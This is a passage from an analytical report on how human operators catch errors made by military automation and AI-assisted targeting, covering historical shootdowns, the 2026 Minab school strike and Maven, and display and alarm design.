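
The two Navy investigations judged the captains by different standards. The 1988 US Department of Defense investigation considered what Rogers had believed and concluded that he acted prudently. The *Gettysburg* investigation found the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain. It acknowledged that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

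Judging people only by what they believed can excuse a failure to make an easy check, while judging them by all the available information can mean assuming they knew which piece would matter. Altitude was clearly the figure to check after the *Vincennes* shootdown, but during the battle it was one of many figures on one of many tracks.

A fairer test is whether the person could have got the information in time and had a reason to look for it before the outcome was known. Rogers's air defence adviser could have checked the altitude in a second or two, and a report of an attacking aircraft was a good reason to do so. If nobody had told the operators on the *Gettysburg* about the IFF fault, they had no such chance, but the people who knew of the fault could have warned them. By this test, the reprimand after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is hard to defend unless the abort evidence was clear to the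 tactical director at the time.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the system or crew reported | What was true | What could have revealed the error | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew reported a descending F-14; consoles showed altitude but no trend | A climbing airliner | Successive altitude readings | Under 4 minutes for the captain; 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent |
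| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | A British aircraft returning to base | A change in its flight path, if the crew had waited | About 1 minute |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | A false track, with a US aircraft nearby | The batteries' mode would have revealed the risk of launch; the Army board also cited evidence available after launch | No figure in Hawley's account |
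| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Unknown aircraft, then a cruise missile | US jets returning to their carrier | Working IFF, the flight plan or the friendly symbols seen elsewhere in the group | No published figure; about 1 minute between shots |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five US missiles | Sunlight reflecting off clouds | The small number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation | Minutes |

Crews fired on the wrong aircraft under both of the approaches to supervision that CSET contrasts. The Army encouraged Patriot crews to trust automation, while the Navy gave Aegis crews more of the decisions. The Patriot crews acted on the system's wrong classifications, whereas the *Vincennes* crew misidentified an aircraft themselves, an error that the system's data could have corrected. Encouraging operators to trust the system more might have helped the *Vincennes* crew, but it might have made the Patriot failures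 worse.

Friendly fire also caused losses over Kuwait and near the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, but why it happened is not yet clear, so any lessons drawn from these incidents would be guesswork.

Accident reports cover only the errors that crews missed, so they can't show what share of errors crews caught. If crews missed four errors, they could have caught 36 others, or 90 per cent of the total, or only four others, or 50 per cent, and the accident reports would be the same. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18 per cent. Even if those engagements were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. This percentage measures how often engagements hit friendly aircraft, not how many mistaken engagements crews stopped.

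The causes are also hard to separate. The *Vincennes* crew was fighting a gun battle and had a misleading IFF code, a poor altitude display and very little time. Investigators cannot rerun the event with only the display improved. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment, although the participants will not face the same danger.

The records have gaps too. The *Vincennes* tapes could not show what Rogers and his closest advisers did at their consoles, so investigators had to rely on testimony for the most important decisions. The Navy withheld parts of the *Gettysburg* report, including many of its conclusions. Early public statements can also repeat the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the airliner had been diving outside its normal corridor.

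Accidents are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will. One case is enough to show that an order to prepare can lead to a missile launch, or that a crew can rely on an IFF system without knowing it is broken. Hawley thinks human factors specialists are good at predicting what kinds of errors a system will produce, but poor at predicting how many or when.

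## Can an operator catch an error in an AI-assisted target list?

An air defence crew judges an aircraft that its radar is currently tracking. Someone reviewing a list of ground targets usually has more time, but has to judge a building from records that other people made, sometimes years earlier. The reviewer can read the whole file carefully and still approve a wrong target, because the evidence of the mistake may not be in that file.

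### From a database entry to a proposed target

The US military's main decision-support system for this work is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) bases its description of Maven largely on a talk by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets of a chosen kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It then proposes which unit should strike, with which weapons and from which direction. After a strike, it can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

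A language model does some of this work. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the model was Anthropic's Claude, which scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest.

Many targets were on file long before Maven existed. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a reprinted Washington Post report, someone then nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it.

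There are two further chances to catch a mistake. Reviewers look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target.

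This is consent control with several people giving consent. But a lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will assess whether striking a naval facility is legal. Unless someone orders vetting or obtains new images, all the later reviews may depend on the same database entry.

### Visible and hidden errors

A reviewer can catch a visible error by noticing that it contradicts information already in view, but a hidden error fits that information, so the reviewer needs evidence from elsewhere to find it.

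| Error in a proposed target | Type | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates fall on a different building from the one described | Visible | Comparing the map with the description |
| Two reports in the file disagree about the site | Visible | Reading both |
| An AI summary leaves out an important report | Hidden | Opening the original reports |
| The building has changed use since the last entry | Hidden | A recent image, a web search or another agency's notes |

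The laboratory experiments on automation bias tested visible errors, since participants could find the correct reading beside the machine's advice or one click away. The catch rates from these experiments therefore do not apply to hidden errors, which a reviewer can catch only by checking information outside the file.

Suppose a share v of errors is visible, and a reviewer catches a visible error with probability a. For hidden errors, let s be the chance that the reviewer looks for outside evidence and f the chance that this evidence reveals the error. If the reviewer also has the time and authority to stop the strike, then

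catch rate = v × a + (1 − v) × s × f.

In an invented example, 30 per cent of errors are visible in the target's file, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those. The reviewer also looks for outside evidence on one target in 20, and this reveals an error that isn't visible in the file 80 per cent of the time. Overall, the reviewer catches about 30 per cent of errors. Reading the file perfectly would raise that only to 33 per cent, but looking for outside evidence on half the targets would raise it to 55 per cent.

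A warning that an entry is old gives the reviewer a reason to check other sources, though it does not show what is wrong with the entry.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A preliminary US military assessment found that the United States had carried out the strike, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

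Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media at first reported at least 175 deaths. Their later figure, cited in Cohen's July CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, was 168 children and 14 adults. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths in total. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157. A Bloomberg investigation found more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, according to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on casualty lists to body bags and caskets, which supports the lists but does not settle the total.

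The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016 and that the school had its own entrance. By 2018, images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website, but the US target database still listed the site as military.

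Reports differ on how old the US information was. The New York Times said the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. RUSI, a British defence research institute, describes the targeting data as roughly nine years old. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, says the records were more than ten years old. These figures may describe different things, since an old record can have a newer image attached.

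The image's age affects what a reviewer could have seen. A seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, after the wall and the playground had appeared, so a close look might have revealed a school. An image more than ten years old might have shown a single military compound. Nobody has published the image the reviewers had.

One analyst did notice the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In terms of the five steps an intervention requires, the analyst noticed and understood the error but had no control that could affect the target list.

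The Decoder adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. If each revalidation used the same database entry, repeating it would have added little. Kaine also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts, and what happens to a target after someone raises one.

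### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The military's software warned that entries were out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. According to Harici, the warnings were built into the database used to develop targets, and a senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list.

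Analysts had been trying to update thousands of entries before the attack. They gave priority to moving targets and to sites that threatened US forces, and left fixed sites until later. This order is sensible for checking where targets are, since buildings do not move, but poor for checking what a building is used for, which can change.

The error of listing a school as a military site may have been hidden, but the age of the entry was visible. The test applied earlier to air defence crews was whether they could have got the missing information in time and had a reason to look for it. Commanders who saw the warnings had a reason to order a check, and a recent image or a web search could have revealed the school. A reviewer who saw only the entry is harder to blame because, as Albergotti notes, they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military without comparing new images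 with old ones.

It would also help to know how many other entries carried the same warning. If most did, the warning would not have set Minab apart, and commanders would have had to choose between delaying much of the list and accepting the risk. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the earlier staffing calculation, reviewing each target twice within a day, for ten minutes each time, would take 20 reviewers on duty at once, though searching for outside evidence could take longer than ten minutes.

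It is unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, reviewed targets before the war. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received fresh vetting. If nobody vetted the site, the military missed a chance to find the error, but if somebody did, the vetting failed and ordering more of it would not be enough.

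The military also had specialists whose job was to prevent harm to civilians. According to Erfan, none of them reviewed the Minab site, and cuts had reduced CENTCOM's team from ten people to one. A CENTCOM spokesman quoted by TribLive denied that only one person was assigned to this work but gave no other figure.

### What part did AI play?

In the first weeks, officials blamed people and data. They told The New York Times that the mistake was due to "human error in wartime" and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more images and public information than human analysts can.

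Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, but the article lists overreliance on AI as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

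These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The database entry was wrong for reasons unrelated to Maven, but Maven may still have moved the site up the list, or helped set a pace that left no time to update the entry. Staff may also have skipped checks that they thought the software was doing, which would be automation bias. But nobody has shown that the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence handled this target.

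Whether AI would have avoided the mistake, as Albergotti claims, depends on the system. One that compared old and new images, or searched the web, might well have found the school. Maven, as the military was using it that day, did not flag the problem. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the systems largely worked as programmed. Even if so, software that works as programmed can still miss errors that its users expect it to catch.

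CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are also hard to reconcile. One describes warnings that commanders bypassed, and the other describes staff who relied on Maven for a warning it never gave. Both could be right if the warnings appeared in the database but not in Maven, or if different people used the two systems.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, which might settle this. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April. CENTCOM still had it in July, when a US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. CNN's sources also said nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike, but the US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review. For now, most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or to defend it.

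### Is a machine recheck independent?

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

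A second check is most useful when it does not fail in the same cases as the first. The chance that an error gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Two independent checks that each miss 20 per cent of errors together let through 4 per cent of errors. If the second check misses everything the first one missed, 20 per cent get through.

Rereading the same records can uncover visible errors, such as two reports that disagree, and a computer may do this better than a tired analyst. But rereading can't reveal that a building became a school if every record describes a naval facility. For Minab, the recheck would have needed the 2019 note, a recent image or the school's website. The added public information is the more promising change because it comes from outside the military's records. However, some schools have no website, and an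 enemy can label a military site as a school.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative database. If it flags a wrong entry and a commander removes that target, the entry stays wrong until someone edits it, and the target may return on a later list. Flags help only if someone acts on them, and commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had. Staff may also check less themselves now that Maven rechecks entries, as people did in laboratory studies of reliable automation.

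### Lavender and the errors commanders accept

Lavender, a disputed Israeli system used in Gaza, was designed to identify members of Hamas and reportedly made errors as much as 10 per cent of the time. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that, early in the war, military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices.

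The +972 report, published in April 2024, quoted an intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target. Personnel used that time mainly to confirm that the person Lavender had marked was a man. This check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man whom the system confused with a Hamas member of the same name. Finding that error requires examining the underlying intelligence, so a longer review would help only if the reviewer used the time to do so.

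The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides agree that people took part in the decisions but disagree about what those people checked. Neither has published records of how long reviews took or how often reviewers rejected a name.

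+972 also reported that the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90 per cent accurate. If so, commanders knew roughly how often it was wrong and accepted that rate. About 100 of every 1,000 people it marked would be marked wrongly, and checking each person's sex would catch few of these errors. Blaming individual reviewers for automation bias would then overlook the main decision, which their commanders made before the reviews began.

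### A false report about a Chinese ship

An AI error can also reach commanders inside a report that a person has written. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces in the Middle East had prepared to board a Chinese ship because they believed it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating's summary, the belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

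Too little is known to say whether this was automation bias, though Keating calls it an apparent textbook case. CNN did not establish how the analyst used AI. The analyst may have accepted a false output without checking it, or may have checked it against sources that were also wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

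Officers who receive such a report may not know that AI helped to produce it. They see a colleague's conclusion, so they may not check it as carefully as they might check a machine's output. Marking which statements came from a model, and from which sources, would give them a reason to check. Somebody caught this error before the boarding, but other commands cannot copy the check without knowing how it was done.

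### Maven in Somalia

The Minab and Chinese ship cases are single incidents, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, covers a longer period. Maven's early image-recognition software reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose after its introduction and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm.

That result counts against confident claims that AI made US strikes in Somalia safer for civilians. It does not show that AI caused the increase, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, for example, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of the country. Total harm also depends on the number of strikes:

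civilian deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike.

If the number of strikes doubled and the average deaths per strike fell by a quarter, total deaths would still rise by half. Maven might be one reason there were more strikes.

Shabibi also describes a disputed strike in Syria. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severed the arm of a third, who said all three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was inside.

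A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same period and under the same rules. Outside researchers can't yet do this, because the number of strikes that Maven supported is classified.

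## What should the display show, and when should it raise an alarm?

The consoles on the USS *Vincennes* showed the airliner's altitude but not its trend, and the operators on the USS *Gettysburg* did not know that their IFF system was faulty. A display can help operators notice and understand such errors by making the evidence they already have clearer and adding evidence they lack. It cannot give them authority to act, and it saves time only by making checks quicker.

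### Trends instead of single readings

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who run an air defence battle together.

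The researchers first watched experienced crews fight simulated battles with existing equipment. Under pressure, officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. These errors reflect limits of short-term memory, which stress makes worse. They are dangerous because officers mostly judged a track by matching it to patterns they knew, so an officer who misremembered a climb as a descent would match the aircraft to the wrong pattern. Matching made up 87 per cent of their exchanges of information about the situation, and working out a new explanation made up 12 per cent.

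The prototype shows the aircraft's history so that nobody has to remember it. One panel traces the aircraft's path so far on a plot of altitude against distance from the ship, so a climbing airliner appears as a rising line. The plot also marks where the aircraft's weapons could reach the ship and where the ship's weapons could reach the aircraft. An arrow beside the altitude figure shows whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending.

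A trend needs enough readings to be trustworthy. If each altitude reading has a typical error of σ, and the computer compares two readings taken T apart, then

typical error in the climb rate = √2 × σ / T.

Suppose each altitude reading is typically off by 200 feet. A climb rate calculated from two readings four seconds apart will then typically be wrong by about 4,200 feet per minute, enough to make a climbing airliner appear to be diving. Using readings 40 seconds apart cuts the error to about 420 feet per minute, but makes the arrow slow to show a real dive. The plotted path partly avoids this problem because the operator can see how much the readings scatter.

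### Evidence for and against an identification

The crews in the early TADMUS tests also tended to keep their first assessment of a track regardless of what they learned later. A second panel addresses this confirmation bias by listing the evidence for the current identification, the evidence against it, what is unknown, and what the officer must assume to accept it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, the officer may have to assume that it is armed. Seeing that assumption listed may prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to check.

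Some older evidence supports this approach. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, cites a study in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced confirmation bias among Army intelligence analysts.

Hutchins and colleagues also distinguish status displays, which show the situation, from command displays, which tell the user what to do. To check a command, an operator has to work backwards from the recommended action to the situation that would justify it. Officers who tried early versions of the prototype wanted the raw data when deciding whether to engage, so the designers kept it available for every track.

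Commands are faster to follow, which makes them attractive in air defence, but they can do more harm when wrong. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people searched for objects while wearing a headset that overlaid cues on their view. When an arrow indicated the target's location, they were 89 per cent accurate if the arrow was right and 13 per cent accurate if it was wrong. With a less directive icon, the figures were 80 and 43 per cent.

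Which cue is better depends on how often it is right. If r is the share of right cues, the arrow gives higher overall accuracy when

89r + 13(1 − r) > 80r + 43(1 − r),

which is when r is above about 77 per cent. The cues in the experiment were right about six times in seven, so on these averages the arrow still won. But the sum treats every mistake as equally bad. If following a wrong cue kills an airliner's passengers, the cue has to be right far more often before the arrow is worth its extra speed.

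### The test with Navy crews

Eight experienced Navy teams tried the TADMUS prototype in a simulator. Each team completed four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The scenarios had many contacts, many ambiguous tracks and little time.

At set moments the experimenters asked teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype picked out significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not at the end, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Teams issued warnings and aimed fire-control radar at aircraft about as often with the prototype as without it.

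Teams also talked less with the prototype, passing less sensor data by voice and needing fewer clarifications about speed, altitude and IFF. This could matter for catching errors, because on the *Vincennes* the false report of a descent spread by voice.

These results come from military crews doing something close to their real job, which is rare in display experiments, but they don't include a catch rate. Morrison and colleagues measured whether teams noticed threats and defended themselves, but did not report how often the teams engaged friendly or neutral aircraft. The panels were also tested together, so nobody can tell how much the altitude plot or the list of evidence contributed. The version tested was an earlier one that lacked the final version's built-in map.

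The officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. But they spent more time on the panels for quick decisions and found text-heavy panels harder to use, so an officer with 20 seconds to decide might not read the list.

Ratings are weak evidence in any case. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems about the displays future supervisors would need. They asked about tasks and what automation might do, but avoided asking which designs the specialists preferred, because earlier research had shown that even experts have poor intuitions about which displays work.

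### Ecological interface design

The altitude plot resembles displays made with ecological interface design, a broader method that Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992. Designers using this method first describe the controlled system at several levels, from its purpose, through the physical laws and functions that serve it, down to individual parts. They then draw the constraints that govern the system, so that an operator can see when something violates one.

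In a heating plant, for instance, the energy going in must equal the energy stored plus the energy leaving. A display can draw this balance as a shape that distorts if there is a leak. The operator can notice the distortion even if no designer foresaw that leak or wrote an alarm for it. The method therefore suits rare, unfamiliar faults, the ones automation leaves to people. It is also meant to let people handle routine events by looking and acting, without reasoning through each one.

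Applied to air defence, the method begins with the purpose of stopping attackers without hitting anyone else. The constraints include how fast an aircraft can fly and turn, how far its weapons reach, and how long an interceptor takes to arrive. One thing a display could draw from these is the time left to check:

time to check = (range − reach of the aircraft's weapons) / closing speed − interceptor flight time.

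Suppose an aircraft is 40 kilometres from a ship and closing at 250 metres per second, with missiles that could reach the ship from 15 kilometres. It will be in range in 100 seconds. If an interceptor takes 20 seconds to hit it, the crew has 80 seconds to decide whether to fire. An officer who can see that time counting down on the screen may use 20 seconds of it for a radio call, when he might otherwise feel rushed and fire at once.

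Drawing physical constraints on the display should also expose some false tracks, because electronic interference can produce an object that jumps or accelerates as no aircraft could. It helps much less in telling an airliner from an attacker, since both can fly the same path and a pilot's intentions are not a physical constraint. The display also depends on its sensors, and a faulty sensor can produce a convincing picture of something that isn't there. The TADMUS results support the method only indirectly, because the prototype's designers worked mainly from theories of how experts recognise situations. Its success would not show that a fully ecological display raises the catch rate.

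### The age and origin of data

Unless a display marks the age of its data, old and new figures look the same, and the operator also has to remember when each one arrived. The TADMUS prototype shows current data in bright blue-green and older data in grey. It lists alerts by age rather than clock time, because officers wanted to know how old an alert was and should not have to calculate it.

The display can show the age of a moving track's last known position as a circle that grows around it. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second could be anywhere within 7.5 kilometres of that position after 30 seconds. If the system assigns the aircraft an IFF reply from outside the circle, there is an error. A circle might have made the stray code on the *Vincennes* look suspicious, because the operator's device was still receiving replies from near the airport that the airliner had left.

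A building doesn't move, so the relevant risk is that its use has changed since it was recorded. If 2 per cent of buildings of a certain kind change use each year (an invented rate), the chance that a record is out of date after n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 13 per cent after seven years and 18 per cent after ten. Reviewers can weigh a probability against the harm of a mistake more easily than they can weigh a date.

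Commanders bypassed warnings about the age of entries before the Minab strike, so showing an entry's age does not ensure that anyone checks it. A display could also rank old entries by how likely the site is to have changed and how many people are nearby, and let the operator open a recent satellite image with one click.

The origin of data matters because people can mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose a track is equally likely to be hostile or not, and a certain kind of report multiplies the odds that it is hostile by four. Three independent reports raise the probability to 98 per cent. If three people repeat one operator's report, it still counts as one report, and the probability is 80 per cent. Grouping reports by the sensor or person they came from would let an officer see the difference. It would also help with a language model's summary, where each statement needs a link to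 the original report.

These arguments are based on arithmetic and accidents. The TADMUS test neither measured the effect of showing age nor included links to sources of this kind.

### The health of sensors and links

Operators can allow for a failed sensor only if they know about it, and a missing IFF reply looks the same whether the IFF equipment is working or broken. A green status light is a poor remedy because equipment can pass its self-test and still miss replies.

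A more informative display would show how many of the aircraft already known by other means to be friendly are replying. From "IFF: 4 of 20 known friendly aircraft replying", an operator could see that a missing reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The count becomes more reliable as more friendly aircraft are in the air, which is when the crew most needs it. With only two aircraft to count, it would give the crew very little information.

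If the data link that shares tracks between ships fails, the last friendly symbols may stay on the screen or disappear, and either could mislead the operator. The display should show the time of the last update and which tracks came only from the link.

Research on health displays has mostly tested whether people like or understand them. *Robot Health Indicator* (2023), for example, compared three versions of a health bar by how easily people could tell when and why to change a robot's level of autonomy. A version that scores well might still not help operators catch a fault while they are busy with other work.

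### The mode, and what the next command will do

The director who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" before the second shootdown in 2003 may have known that the batteries were in automatic mode but forgotten what that meant. If so, a label reading "automatic" might not have helped.

A control is safer if its label states what will happen when it is used. Instead of "Ready", a button could read "Ready launcher 2: will fire at track 27 immediately". The operator then does not have to combine the mode, the launcher's state and the selected target from memory. The wording has to change whenever any of these changes, so the combat system must work out the effect of a command before anyone gives it. An order given by voice bypasses the button, so the person who receives it would need to see the same wording and be free to question the order.

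The TADMUS prototype addresses a related limit of memory, forgetting what remains to be done. In the early tests, most of the recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures. One panel therefore shows each planned action as a bar spanning the earliest and latest times it would work, and colours the actions already taken. Hutchins and colleagues wanted the panel to assist officers' judgement, not replace it as a checklist would. It may help an officer see that there is still time to wait. But an officer watching the bars run out might also feel pushed to complete the sequence on an aircraft that nobody has properly identified.

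### Displayed confidence

An operator who knows that a system is right 95 per cent of the time doesn't know whether it is right in a particular case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots in simulated icing conditions a display that continually updated the system's confidence and showed its recent trend. These pilots' trust matched the system's accuracy better than that of pilots who knew only its overall reliability, and they stalled the aircraft less often.

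Other people have made poor use of the same kind of information. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. Its sensitivity was 3, so it would be right about 93 per cent of the time if half the trials contained signals. People using the aid performed about as poorly as the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled for combining its advice with their own judgement. Pairs of people working together did better. The main fault was algorithm aversion, or at least a failure to use good advice.

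Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that participants who were told how often the aid's signals were right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. This information could help weapons operators more than it helped participants in the laboratory, because operators may never see enough errors to learn from.

Another weakness of a confidence figure is that it comes from the machine whose output is in doubt. If interference creates a false track, the classifier may label it a missile with high confidence. The figure is useful when good data fit two explanations, but it cannot be the only protection against bad data. The operator also needs to see the sensor health and the evidence itself.

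### Explanations and transparency

Designers can also have a system explain itself. A model by Chen and colleagues divides this transparency into three levels: the system's current actions and goals, its reasoning, and the outcomes it predicts. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested a planner for unmanned vehicles with these levels added one at a time. Operators performed better with each added level, and they did not become slower or report more workload.

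More explanation has also made people accept more wrong advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy of three vehicles with help from a route-planning agent. The agent was 66 per cent reliable, according to *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, which reports on the same task. In the first experiment, participants knew only about their current route, and seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent. When the explanation also included information that created ambiguity, complacency rose again and performance fell.

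In a second experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the suggested one, and the agent's reasons made little difference. This suggests that an explanation is most useful to people who lack the evidence behind it, but those people are also least able to check whether it is true. Giving operators the evidence avoids this problem if they have time to read it.

Research as a whole supports transparency more than the convoy experiment does. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which counted raw data, stated confidence and explanations all as transparency.

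| Effect of transparency, in standard deviations | Routine work | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |

Errors fell in both situations, but by less than half as much when the automation failed, which is when a supervisor is supposed to help. Dependence also rose most when the automation failed. The averages cover very different tasks, so they do not prove that transparency led people to follow wrong advice, but they are a reason to measure behaviour during failures separately. A 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues, also cited by Short, found several studies where transparency did not improve accuracy and none where it significantly reduced accuracy. The convoy experiment is an exception.

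In Short's own two experiments, 371 participants decided whether to close a school using a snow forecast that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Some also saw the raw data, which tended to help most when the forecast was less reliable. Similarly, Gegoff and colleagues (2024) found that greater transparency in an unmanned vehicle task made people less likely to reject good advice from a 65 per cent reliable aid, but not from a 90 per cent reliable one.

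High reliability does not mean a weapon needs less transparency. If advice is right nine times in ten, catching errors can improve only one decision in ten, so average accuracy barely changes. If a machine is wrong once in a thousand cases, a display could double the share of errors that operators catch without visibly changing overall accuracy.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

The measures described so far help an operator who is already looking at the right track. An alarm can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere. Suppose a combat system misidentifies one track in 1,000, and an alarm is meant to catch these errors by checking for contradictions in the data. It goes off for 99 per cent of wrong identifications and 1 per cent of correct ones.

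Among 100,000 tracks, 100 identifications are wrong, and the alarm detects 99 of them. It also goes off for 1 per cent of the 99,900 right ones, which is 999 false alarms. Of 1,098 alarms, 99 are true, or about 9 per cent. In general,

share of alarms that are true = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the base rate of errors, h is the share of errors detected and f is the share of right identifications that set off the alarm. Perfect detection would raise the result only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. With events this rare, nearly all the improvement has to come from reducing f.

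A designer can raise the share of alerts that are true by requiring a stronger contradiction before the alarm sounds, but the alarm will then miss more errors. Under the usual bell-curve model, a stricter threshold could make half of the same alarm's alerts true. Alternatively, the designer can add a second check that fails independently of the first, such as a different sensor, and apply it only to tracks that have already set off the alarm.

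| Alarm setting | Errors detected, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 tracks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Stricter threshold | 94 | 94 | 50% |
| Original threshold plus an independent check of equal quality | 98 | 10 | 91% |

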